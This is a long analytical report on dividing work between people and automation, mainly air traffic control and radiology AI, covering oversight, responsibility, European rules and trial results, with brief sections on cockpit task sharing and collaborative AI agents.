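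Researchers on transparency often display the machine's reasons as well. *Effect of ATC Automation Transparency on Acceptance of Resolution Advisories* describes an experiment with two such displays and 16 participants. One group saw the variables that the automation used in its reasoning, while the other had a display from which they could work them out. The groups didn't differ significantly in workload or in how often they accepted the automation's advice, but with so few people in each, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Both groups could also preview the machine's solution and compare it with their own, and no group went without transparency, so the result doesn't show that transparency is useless. It does give designers little reason to expect much from explaining the machine's reasons when people can already see what it would do.

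A clear display of the machine's plan can mislead people if the plan rests on a wrong picture of the traffic. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore recommend that displays help people notice when the machine's picture doesn't match the world, even if the machine can't detect the mismatch. One way is to show which data the machine uses beside the other information available. SAINTEX, for example, didn't use weather data. Its planned turn might look sound on a display, but a list of its inputs could remind the controller to check for a storm. Jalaeian and colleagues based their advice on 120 articles and revised it after 21 practitioners tried it, but they haven't yet tested whether it helps people and machines work together better.

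### Solving problems as the controller would

A machine's solutions might need less explanation if it solved conflicts the way the controller does. Researchers call this match between human and machine strategies strategic conformance. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested it by giving 16 professional controllers proposed solutions to conflicts. They accepted more of the proposals that matched their own style, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

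In TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance*, the matching proposals were replays of the controllers' own earlier solutions, but the controllers believed they came from automation. They rejected 61 of 256 (24%). A machine that copied a controller's past solutions perfectly would therefore still propose something unacceptable about a quarter of the time.

In a follow-up with 14 controllers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined three possible reasons: controllers may solve the same problem differently on different days, they may be biased against the source of the advice, or the way the screen presents a solution may put them off. If controllers are inconsistent, a designer can't predict their next choice even from a perfect record of past ones. If they are biased against automation, copying their solutions more closely won't help much. A poor display would be the easiest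 of the three to fix.

The benefit of matching is also less certain than the first experiment suggests. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* reports a test in which nine trainee controllers accepted matching proposals more often than non-matching ones. The difference was about as large as in earlier studies but wasn't statistically significant, which may be because nine people are too few.

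All these experiments measured how people respond to advice, which is a serial arrangement. In a parallel system, the controller needs to anticipate the machine's solution but doesn't have to approve it. A machine with a familiar style might be easier to anticipate, but whether a controller accepts a proposal doesn't show whether they would have predicted it.

Copying a controller too closely also has drawbacks. The machine would copy bad habits along with good ones. Like an allocator tuned to one person, it would also have to change with every new controller. For a shared sector, it may be better to give the machine one simple style that every controller can learn.

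### Fixing the rules in advance

Controllers in neighbouring sectors avoid many calls by agreeing in advance how flights will cross the boundary. If arrivals always reach a certain altitude before a certain point, the next controller can plan around them without asking. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots that work closely with people, also lists prior agreements as one way to make partners predictable.

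Such a rule takes effort to negotiate and learn but hardly any to use, and the machine doesn't have to guess what the controller intends. A designer could promise, for example, that the machine will never change the altitude of a flight within 20 miles of one of the controller's own, or that it will always start descents at a published point. A controller who can rely on that promise can ignore many of the machine's flights for long stretches.

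The late Amsterdam arrivals in the second Delft trial showed what can happen when the machine breaks such an agreement. An agreement can make a partner more dangerous if people stop checking and the partner then breaks it. Designers should therefore test the machine against every agreement before it handles traffic, and a program should warn the controller as soon as a flight is about to miss an agreed altitude.

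Fixed rules also work badly when something unusual happens, such as when a thunderstorm closes the usual route or an aircraft can't descend on time. Guiost and colleagues found that AMANDA's controllers were still uncertain about the paths of aircraft arriving from neighbouring sectors, and proposed extending the workspace so that one sector could publish to the next only the solutions that the next sector needed. Combining rules for routine flights with messages for exceptions seems better than using either alone.

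### How much should they tell each other?

It is tempting to think that dividing the flights makes communication unnecessary. Johnson and colleagues quote an old warning by March, Simon and Guetzkow that treating work purely as a problem of assignment makes coordination problems disappear, but only on paper. In *Coactive Design*, partners in joint work have to be observable, predictable and directable, and these requirements apply in both directions:

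- **Observable:** each partner makes the relevant parts of its state and knowledge visible, and can interpret what the other shows.
- **Predictable:** each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it, and takes the other's actions into account.
- **Directable:** each can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

The table applies these requirements to three of the machines that controllers have worked with.

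| | SAINTEX | First Delft trial | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller see its next step? | Yes, the planned turn and its deadline | No, only the clearances already sent | Yes, the path and timed instructions |
| Can it use the controller's plan? | No | No | Yes, once someone enters it |
| Can the controller predict its solutions? | Partly, since it could only turn one aircraft | Not reliably | Largely, since a controller chooses the strategy |
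| Can the controller change its plan without taking over? | No | No | Yes, by adding constraints |

STAR does best overall, but it is also the machine that can do the least without a person. Johnson and colleagues warn against just maximising the three qualities, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. The partners need only enough information to manage how their work depends on each other.

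Messages can use up the time a parallel system saves. In the earlier example with twenty flights, when the computer took half the flights, the controller saved 300 seconds before any interference. Suppose the computer announces three changes of plan for each of its ten flights, and the controller needs ten seconds to read each one and judge its effect. The controller then spends 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 seconds on announcements, which uses up the whole saving. If the computer announces only the six changes that affect the controller's flights, the controller spends 60 seconds on them.

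Saying too little creates a different risk. *Human communication, mutual awareness and system dependability* (2001), which draws on field studies of air traffic control, links reliable cooperation to people's ability to detect, correct and prevent errors. A controller who doesn't see the machine's plans can't catch a mistake in them until an aircraft has turned or descended.

However, to send only the six messages that matter, the machine must identify which of its changes affect the controller's plans. It can compare its paths with the routes and clearances already in the computer, but not with a climb that the controller has decided on and not yet entered. If the controller has to enter every intention, the controller's work shifts from reading messages to entering plans, as it did in AMANDA.

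The machine could get some of this information from work the controller does anyway. If a controller uses a tool like the one in the second Delft trial to check one of the machine's flights against one of their own, a change to either flight would probably matter to them. The machine could then report any change to its flight, but not changes to flights the controller hasn't checked. Some of these messages would be unnecessary, because a controller may check a pair, find no problem and forget about it. But an unnecessary message takes only a few seconds, which is acceptable if the machine can leave out most of the others.

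## Who has the last word, and who answers for the result?

In his trials, de Rooij assumed that the controller is responsible for every flight, including those the machine handles. The controller has to watch the machine's flights to notice and prevent its mistakes, but a parallel system saves time only if the controller leaves those flights alone.

How much watching this takes depends on how soon a mistake becomes impossible to correct. Suppose the machine has *n* flights, one look at a flight takes *s* seconds, and the controller has *w* seconds to catch a mistake after it becomes visible. To catch every mistake, the controller has to spend this share of the time watching:

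*n·s*/*w*.

If a controller has twenty flights to watch, needs five seconds to check each one, and has two minutes to catch a mistake (all invented figures), watching takes 100 of every 120 seconds, or 83% of the controller's time. If mistakes become visible eight minutes ahead, watching takes 21%. Five seconds is probably too short, because judging a flight also requires looking at the aircraft around it. A controller who answers for a machine that gives little warning of its mistakes is therefore a supervisor, even if the designers call the role something else.

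### Must people always be in command?

Charles Billings, a NASA researcher, gave the classic argument for human command in the 1990s. He argued that people are responsible for what happens in a human-machine system, so they must command it, which requires them to be involved and informed. Jalaeian and colleagues make nearly the same argument today, saying that people must be able to take full control because they answer for the results even while the automation is in control.

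This argument takes responsibility as given and infers from it who should have command. But if responsibility and command go together, perhaps a controller who can't in practice command a flight shouldn't answer for it.

Jalaeian and colleagues add that people need enough time to monitor the automation and step in, so their workload shouldn't force them to rely on it. This condition is hard to meet. Maastricht hopes the same staff will handle more traffic, which seems to violate it.

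The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman also wants people in charge, but he argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses the picture. Shneiderman prefers to treat computers as powerful tools rather than teammates. He makes an exception for devices such as airbags, which have to act faster than a person can.

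A controller could command a machine in a similar way, by setting limits in advance and leaving it alone within them. With this kind of delegation, the controller wouldn't have to check every clearance. But a collision can't be undone the way a bad picture can be deleted, so someone has to establish beforehand that the machine is safe within its limits.

### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

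Frank Flemisch and colleagues argued in 2012 that ability, authority and responsibility have to match. Nobody should have more authority than they are able to use, or more responsibility than their authority allows them to meet.

The second Delft trial broke the second half of this rule. Controllers were supposedly responsible for every flight, but they couldn't give orders to the machine's aircraft or take back control of them. If two of these aircraft had come too close, the controller would have been responsible but unable to separate them. That is acceptable in a simulator but would be unfair in a real control room.

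*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) likewise treats the ability to control a system as a necessary condition for responsibility. The more the automation does, the harder it becomes to separate the person's contribution from the machine's, which creates a "responsibility gap". The model estimates the person's contribution as

*R* = *H*(*Z*|*Y*)/*H*(*Z*),

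where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the machine's output. Suppose a machine proposes one of two options, each equally often. If the operator always approves, *R* is 0, because the machine's output settles the outcome. If the operator overrules a random 1% of proposals, *R* is about 8%. The operator's formal duty may be the same in both cases.

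The model measures influence, which is different from blame. A controller who ignores an obvious warning contributes nothing to the outcome by this measure but may be the person most at fault.

Flemisch's rule is also difficult to apply to the machine, which can have ability and authority but can't pay damages or lose a licence. If ARGOS is to be solely responsible for basic traffic, as Maastricht plans, the controller can't be responsible for that traffic. Responsibility then has to pass to the people who set the machine's limits, approve it for use and decide which flights it gets.

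Aviation already has one arrangement in which responsibility moves with authority. The onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* (2022) describes how these orders replaced the controller's orders for avoiding a collision.

International rules did not at first make it clear enough whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when the two conflicted. In 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to descend while their TCAS was instructing them to climb. The crew followed the controller. The crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft also descended, following their own TCAS, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Pilots must now follow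 TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to do so, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again once the aircraft returns to its clearance or the pilot accepts a new one.

In a shared sector, the moments when responsibility passes between controller and machine must be just as clear, but they are harder to define. A TCAS order usually lasts less than a minute, whereas a machine may handle a flight for fifteen minutes while the controller steers other flights around it.

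### Control without approving every action

*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it still has no agreed definition. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later set two conditions for such control. The system has to respond to the reasons that matter to people, and some person has to be able to accept its behaviour as their own.

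Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A machine that handles overflights could meet the first if it takes account of what a good controller would, including storms and military zones. It could meet the second if particular people understand its limits and accept responsibility for using it within them. SAINTEX would have failed the first condition because it ignored the weather, even though controllers could take conflicts back from it.

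Liu and Xu also recommend giving machines authority according to risk. A machine may decide routine, low-risk matters by itself, make proposals under supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a person's decision when it is high. In air traffic control, the machine's authority depends on whether the designer rates the work as a whole or each flight separately. The work as a whole is high-risk, so the machine could only advise. A single overflight with no other aircraft near it is arguably low-risk, so the machine could handle it alone, but where human authority ends would then depend on the allocator's judgement.

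High stakes don't always favour a human decision, either, as the F-16's automatic pull-up shows.

### Equal partners with an off switch

Rieth and Hagemann discuss the idea of automation as an equal team player, but most controllers in the first Delft trial didn't think of their work with the machine as teamwork. A machine could become more equal in daily work if it were able to start actions, propose transfers and object to a plan. That would not make it equally accountable for an accident, because only the person has a career and a licence to lose.

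Inga and colleagues want a symmetric relationship between person and machine within the task, with roles that can change, but they think people should still be able to switch the machine off completely.

An off switch is of limited use if the machine is handling twenty flights, because the controller would suddenly have to handle all of them. Controllers would have good reason not to press it in heavy traffic, when a fault might do the most harm. They also need smaller steps, such as taking back one flight, stopping the machine from receiving new ones, or cancelling its planned clearances while its aircraft continue on their present ones. A supervisor who can call in more staff may be better able to decide on a full shutdown.

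The power to take flights back could also restore the duty to watch them, because after an accident a lawyer could ask why the controller didn't use it. The rules would have to say when the controller must act, for example after an alert that leaves enough time, and otherwise let the controller leave the machine's flights alone. With such a rule, this position seems the best of the four, because the controller and the machine can work as equals from minute to minute, while the people who decide what work the machine gets answer for that decision.

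### What European rules and plans allow

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the person using them. A Level 0 system processes information without direct interaction with the user or any link to a decision, and a Level 1 system assists a person who decides. A Level 2 system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and a Level 3 system may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

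EASA's 2024 concept paper divides Level 2 AI into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach their own goal, with tasks divided in advance. In collaboration, the person and the AI pursue a shared goal, share their understanding of the situation and can reassign tasks as they work. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes Level 3A as AI that decides and acts but that people can override. At Level 3B, no person oversees the operation.

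These levels fit parallel systems awkwardly because they combine how independent the machine is with how closely it works with people. The machine in the second Delft trial sent clearances without approval, but the fixed allocation resembles cooperation, the lower form of Level 2. AMANDA shared far more of its picture with the controllers, as in collaboration, but could do much less alone. The last stage of ARGOS would work unsupervised and call for a person when necessary, which seems closest to 3A.

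EASA's rulemaking hasn't reached that stage. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation, and that September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards such requirements. In June, it published a draft of its next concept paper (EASA, 2026), which explores Level 3, including operations with the person at a distance or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The draft is guidance, so it doesn't authorise anyone to run such a system.

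EASA warns that just putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. One question it leaves to regulators is who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

EASA suggests that the evidence required for a tool used by aviation organisations should depend on whether people check its results. A tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it should be qualified if they rely on that output in safety-related work without such verification. The same reasoning suggests that if controllers no longer approve the machine's decisions, much of the checking moves to the engineers and regulators who test it before it handles traffic.

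#### The Master Plan

SESAR sets out its levels of automation in the European ATM Master Plan. This is a development plan, so its levels do not give legal permission. Up to level 2, a person starts every action. At level 3 (conditional automation), the machine can start some actions itself. At level 4 (confined automation), it decides everything within its scope.

The scope could be a set of flights, as in the Delft trials, or a period of the day. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* gives night traffic as an example of when ARGOS might carry out solutions by itself. If the machine controlled the whole sector at night, there would be no mixed conflicts inside it, and responsibility would be much easier to assign. Difficulties would arise at the sector's boundary and whenever the machine needed a person.

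#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The amount of oversight should fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. Apart from a special rule for remote biometric identification, the article doesn't require anyone to approve each output, so it doesn't rule out a parallel system.

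It does require oversight to be effective, which is harder. For air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists failures such as wrong input data, a wrong prediction, and a solution to one conflict that creates another. A person can catch the last of these by looking at the right aircraft in time, but wrong input data may look normal on the screen.

The Act's rules on listed high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026, and its rules on AI in regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved the amended rules in June.

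These dates matter less for aviation, because Article 14 doesn't apply directly to AI that falls under the EU's aviation safety law. Article 108 requires lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules, and EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response.

| Classification | What may the machine do without approval? | What does the person do? |
|---|---|---|
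| EASA Level 1 | Process information and make suggestions | Decides |
| EASA Level 2 | Make decisions and act | Oversees the machine |
| EASA Level 3 | Run an operation | Can override it (3A) or has no part in it (3B) |
| Master Plan level 3 | Start some actions | Starts the others |
| Master Plan level 4 | Make all decisions within a set scope | Handles what falls outside the scope |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Act, since approval is not generally required | Must be able to understand, overrule and stop it |

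### The ARGOS legal study

IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, says its members are ultimately responsible for their decisions today. It asks whether the controller who relied on the AI, its developer, or the organisation that introduced it would be liable if an AI error caused an accident. CANSO, which represents air navigation service providers, still calls for research on how to divide responsibility and authority between people and digital systems.

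Maastricht commissioned an outside study of this question for ARGOS. The study used the Legal Case, a method from the European research project ALIAS, in which lawyers and engineers work together to find liability problems while a system is still in development. ALIAS II's *Final Report* examines how far new automation may shift liability from operators to manufacturers, designers, service providers and certification bodies.

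According to Hendrickx's summary of the ARGOS study in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, legal claims shift from operators to organisations and producers, and the grounds for them shift from negligence to defectiveness.

The second shift changes what each side has to prove. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the controller took reasonable care, while in a defective-product case it decides whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, so a producer can lose even after working carefully. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It is less clear whether it would cover a system that a control centre builds for its own use.

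At Maastricht, the two targets may be the same organisation. The centre employs the controllers and is also developing the machine, so it could be liable as both employer and producer. Its airspace also lies over four countries, whose negligence laws may differ. Even if someone else pays the damages, a controller could still be prosecuted or lose their licence.

Hendrickx gives only the direction of these shifts, so the study doesn't show how a court would divide the blame between a controller and a machine's producer. Maastricht planned to certify ARGOS through the existing process, which can establish whether the machine is safe enough to use but not who should pay if it fails.

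### One loss of separation, two answers

The division of responsibility matters a great deal, as a hypothetical case shows. The machine is handling flight M, which is level at 35,000 feet, and the controller is handling flight P, which is climbing through that altitude.

1. **10:00.** The machine predicts that the two will pass seven nautical miles apart at 10:08. The legal minimum is five, but Hendrickx's list of requirements for ARGOS asks for eight when the forecast is eight minutes ahead. The machine therefore displays a warning.
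2. **10:02.** The controller, who is busy with a third aircraft, gives P a shortcut. The predicted distance falls to four miles.
3. **10:04.** The machine could solve the conflict by moving M to a free altitude. But its rules leave mixed conflicts to the controller, so it only updates the warning.
4. **10:07.** A short-term conflict alert sounds, and the controller turns P.
5. **10:08.** The aircraft pass four and a half miles apart at the same altitude. Nobody is hurt.

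The controller and the machine could each have prevented this, and so could the engineers, by letting the machine move M. The two divisions differ in who had a duty to act. In the first, the controller is responsible for every flight. In the second, the organisation that runs the machine is responsible for the machine's flights, and the machine must resolve a mixed conflict whenever it has a straightforward solution.

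| | Controller responsible for every flight | Organisation responsible for the machine's flights |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to act at 10:04? | The controller | The machine |
| What would investigators ask first? | Would a careful controller have noticed the warning? | Why did the machine leave M where it was? |
| Who would probably answer? | The controller, and perhaps the employer for the workload | The organisation or the producer |
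| Does the controller answer for the shortcut? | Yes | Possibly, since the warning was already on the screen |

The first division is simple, but it puts the blame on the person who had the least time. It also gives the controller a strong reason to watch M from the start. Under the second division, the controller can leave M alone but must still take care with P. This division can't split responsibility neatly by flight, because separation depends on both aircraft. A court would also look at the actual workload, training and displays, so neither division guarantees the result in the table.

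The second division has a weakness when the machine hands a flight back late. Suppose instead that the machine can't find a solution and returns M to the controller at 10:06. If responsibility moves with the flight, the controller answers for a conflict with two minutes left to solve it, and the organisation can escape liability by having its machine hand flights back just before a conflict. The handover should therefore count only once the controller has accepted the flight with enough time to act. Until then, the machine has to keep trying to separate M from other traffic, and the organisation has to answer for the result.

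## Where else is work shared in this way, and with what results?

Flights often interfere with each other, but one patient's scan rarely affects how a radiologist should read another's. For radiology, the number of cases of interference, *m* in the earlier formula for the controller's time, would be close to zero. Radiology is therefore a good test of whether dividing whole cases works when the two sides rarely interfere with each other. Cockpits and shared documents test the opposite situation, in which nearly everything the person and the machine do affects the same object.

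### Assisted readings against assigned cases

A hospital can have an AI assist the radiologist with every scan, have the AI and a radiologist read every scan independently, or assign each scan to one or the other. Assisted reading is serial, because the AI's output passes through the radiologist. Independent readers can work at the same time, but both read every scan, and someone has to settle their disagreements. The system is parallel only if the AI reports some scans by itself while radiologists report the others.

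*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared assisted readings with assigned cases. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. They saw either the image alone or the image with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

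The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy and made them about 4% slower. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The radiologists didn't ignore the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. They did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worse when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence even though they and the AI had examined the same image. The model that fits their behaviour best is

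log-odds with AI = 0.88 × (log-odds without AI) + 0.26 × (evidence from the AI).

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist puts one patient's probability at 30% because of a faint shadow. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 30%. A radiologist who gave it full weight as separate evidence would go up to 62%. With the weights in the formula, the result is about 40%. In this example, distrust of the AI partly makes up for counting the shadow twice, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make them less accurate.

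Agarwal and colleagues then used the AI's prediction for each case to calculate whether the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist assisted by the AI should decide it. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. This arrangement would roughly halve the cost of radiologists' time.

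This supports dividing whole cases more directly than the meta-analysis of human-AI combinations did. The AI's prediction also offers an easy way to allocate cases, whereas de Rooij's model predicted the complexity of flights poorly. But no hospital has tried this allocation. The calculation also considers one condition at a time, while a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. If a person still has to look at the image for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about the lungs may save little time.

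Assisted reading might also improve with practice. In the same calculation, far more cases would go to assisted radiologists if they combined the evidence correctly. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI that detects blocked arteries in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the blockages it flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. The number of scans rose by 16%, but diagnosis did not slow and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have become less careful about checking it.

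*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports that radiologists and an AI each did better with the other's help. But the radiologists always read their 100 cases first without the AI, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

### Two independent readers

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so an AI can replace one of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews a Swedish trial of this arrangement, ScreenTrustCAD. Compared with two radiologists, a radiologist and an AI found 1.04 times as many cancers (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

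Independent reading avoids one of the mistakes in Agarwal's experiment, because a radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's result can't count the same shadow twice. The trial also tested the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists didn't see the AI's results. The AI couldn't decide a case, but a high enough AI score sent a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it.

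An AI reading mammograms alone may find more cancers than a human reader but also raise more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared an AI with the first human reader in five screening services. The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the human reader found 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of the women for more tests, compared with 5.5% for the human reader. That is about two more cancers found and ten more recalls per 1,000 women. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those recalls a second reader would prevent.

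### MASAI: fewer readings, but a person for every scan

The largest randomised test, the Swedish MASAI trial, used an AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read scans with a risk score from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

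Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support needed 44% fewer readings than ordinary double reading and found 29% more cancers. The detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

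| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial establishes that AI-supported reading was not much worse on interval cancers. Lund University reports 12% fewer, but the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be lower, the same or somewhat higher. The top of that range is below the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit. The evidence for better detection is stronger.

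MASAI is also the best argument for assisted reading, because radiologists used the AI's marks and detection improved. The AI in Agarwal's experiment gave a probability, and pointing to a small spot may help more. But the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of sorting the scans.

In MASAI, the AI assigned the work but couldn't issue a result, and a radiologist read every scan, so the system isn't parallel. This arrangement was almost the reverse of the second Delft trial, where the machine could send clearances but had no control over which flights it handled.

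This limits how much reading such a system can save. If two radiologists read a share *p* of the scans and one reads the rest, the saving compared with double reading is (1 − *p*)/2. A saving of 44% means that about 12% of scans had two readers. The most it could save is 50%, if every scan had one reader. To save more, a screening programme must leave some scans to the AI alone. Europe now allows this for some normal scans. The company Vara received certification for it in September 2026, covering 32 countries, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

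### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays is the clearest example of a parallel system in radiology. The AI reports the X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists report the others. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company Oxipit received the first European approval for such a system. British rules still require a person to sign every report.

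The possible saving is the share of X-rays that are normal multiplied by the share of those that the AI recognises as normal. Radiology Today describes a Danish study with a very cautious AI, which identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* reports a larger saving. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, found the largest saving of the three studies, at five British hospital sites.

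| Study | X-rays that were normal | Normal X-rays the AI recognised | Share of all X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish study | 28% | 28% | 7.8% |
| 2024 multicentre study | 29% | About half | 15% |
| Storey and colleagues | About 53%, calculated from their other figures | 35% | 18.5% |

As with easy flights, the time saved is probably less than the last column suggests, because a normal X-ray usually takes less time to report than a complicated one.

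Storey and colleagues ran the AI for a year without doctors acting on its results. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Experts reviewed the cases where it disagreed with radiologists' reports and found 31 clinically significant misses by the AI. That is about one miss for every 400 X-rays it called normal, which is more useful than the rate across all the X-rays (0.05%) because the AI would have reported only the ones it called normal. A fair comparison with radiologists would also require knowing how often they miss something when they call an X-ray normal.

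Mistakes would be hard to find once nobody else read the AI's X-rays. A controller can see two aircraft getting closer, but a patient with a missed tumour may feel well for months. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI calls normal. The sample would have to be fairly large. A 5% sample of 12,422 X-rays would be 621, with between one and two misses on average, so a doubling of the miss rate could go unnoticed for a year.

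They also expect two effects on radiologists that controllers might recognise. The remaining X-rays would be harder on average, and radiologists who rarely saw normal ones might become less confident about calling an X-ray normal. Sending radiologists a random sample of normal X-rays would give them practice and help with the audit, but it would reduce the saving.

Even a correctly classified X-ray may not be enough to decide what care a patient needs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan despite a normal X-ray. An allocator that uses only the image would classify this patient as an easy case. Patients may also object to the arrangement. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI.

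Some radiology researchers want to divide the work further. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on Agarwal's experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. They argue that AI and radiologists should have separate roles because AI assistance often doesn't bring the expected improvement. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar called for new ways to certify such systems and said AI couldn't yet do the range of tasks that a senior trainee does.

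Writing complete reports is harder than recognising normal X-rays. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a comparison of four generative models in which 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable, depending on the model. A hospital could therefore have good evidence for one model's reports on normal X-rays and very little for another model's full reports.

### Sharing tasks in a cockpit

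A pilot and an assistant can divide their tasks, but all the tasks concern the same aircraft. If the assistant prepares a landing at one airport while the pilot plans a diversion to another, neither has interfered with the other's task, but only one of the plans can be used.

Cockpits already contain machines that act by themselves. In *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming*, Palanque describes the autopilot and the flight warning system as partners working alongside the captain and first officer. A newer idea is to let software decide which partner takes which task.

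The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a task-sharing display with 19 commercial pilots in a simulator. The display listed the pending tasks and showed whether the pilot or the assistance system should do each one. It could assign tasks automatically, for example based on the pilot's current performance, and the pilot could change the assignment. Each pilot faced four situations, once with the display and once without.

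| | Less automated version | More automated version |
|---|---|---|
| Reassigning a task | The pilot had to agree | The change took effect automatically |
| Making a decision | The pilot chose from several options | The pilot accepted or rejected one recommendation |

The more automated version resembles the French assisted explicit mode, in which a controller could correct the computer's allocation. This version was parallel in assigning tasks but serial in making decisions, since the pilot still had to accept the recommendation. Because the two versions differed in both task assignment and decision making, comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

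DLR concluded from the initial results that the display can support a pilot who flies alone for part or all of a flight. It gave no figures for workload or errors, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. In a second test that autumn, DLR (2025) had 21 pilots use an assistant that followed their conversations with air traffic control and supported their decisions. The assistant mainly gave advice, so the test is less relevant to parallel work.

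### An agent in the same document

AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, can now work in the same files as people. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built a workspace where a person and an agent could both work on a travel plan, part of a research paper or a data analysis. Each could act or send messages without waiting for the other, and the system notified the agent when something changed.

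In 150 sessions, 99 people each worked with an agent on tasks such as planning travel. The joint result beat that of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research writing. Part of this advantage must come from extra information, because the agent working alone had only the initial request, while people in the joint sessions could tell their agent which cities or papers they wanted. The experiment had no people working alone, so it can't show whether the agent improved their work.

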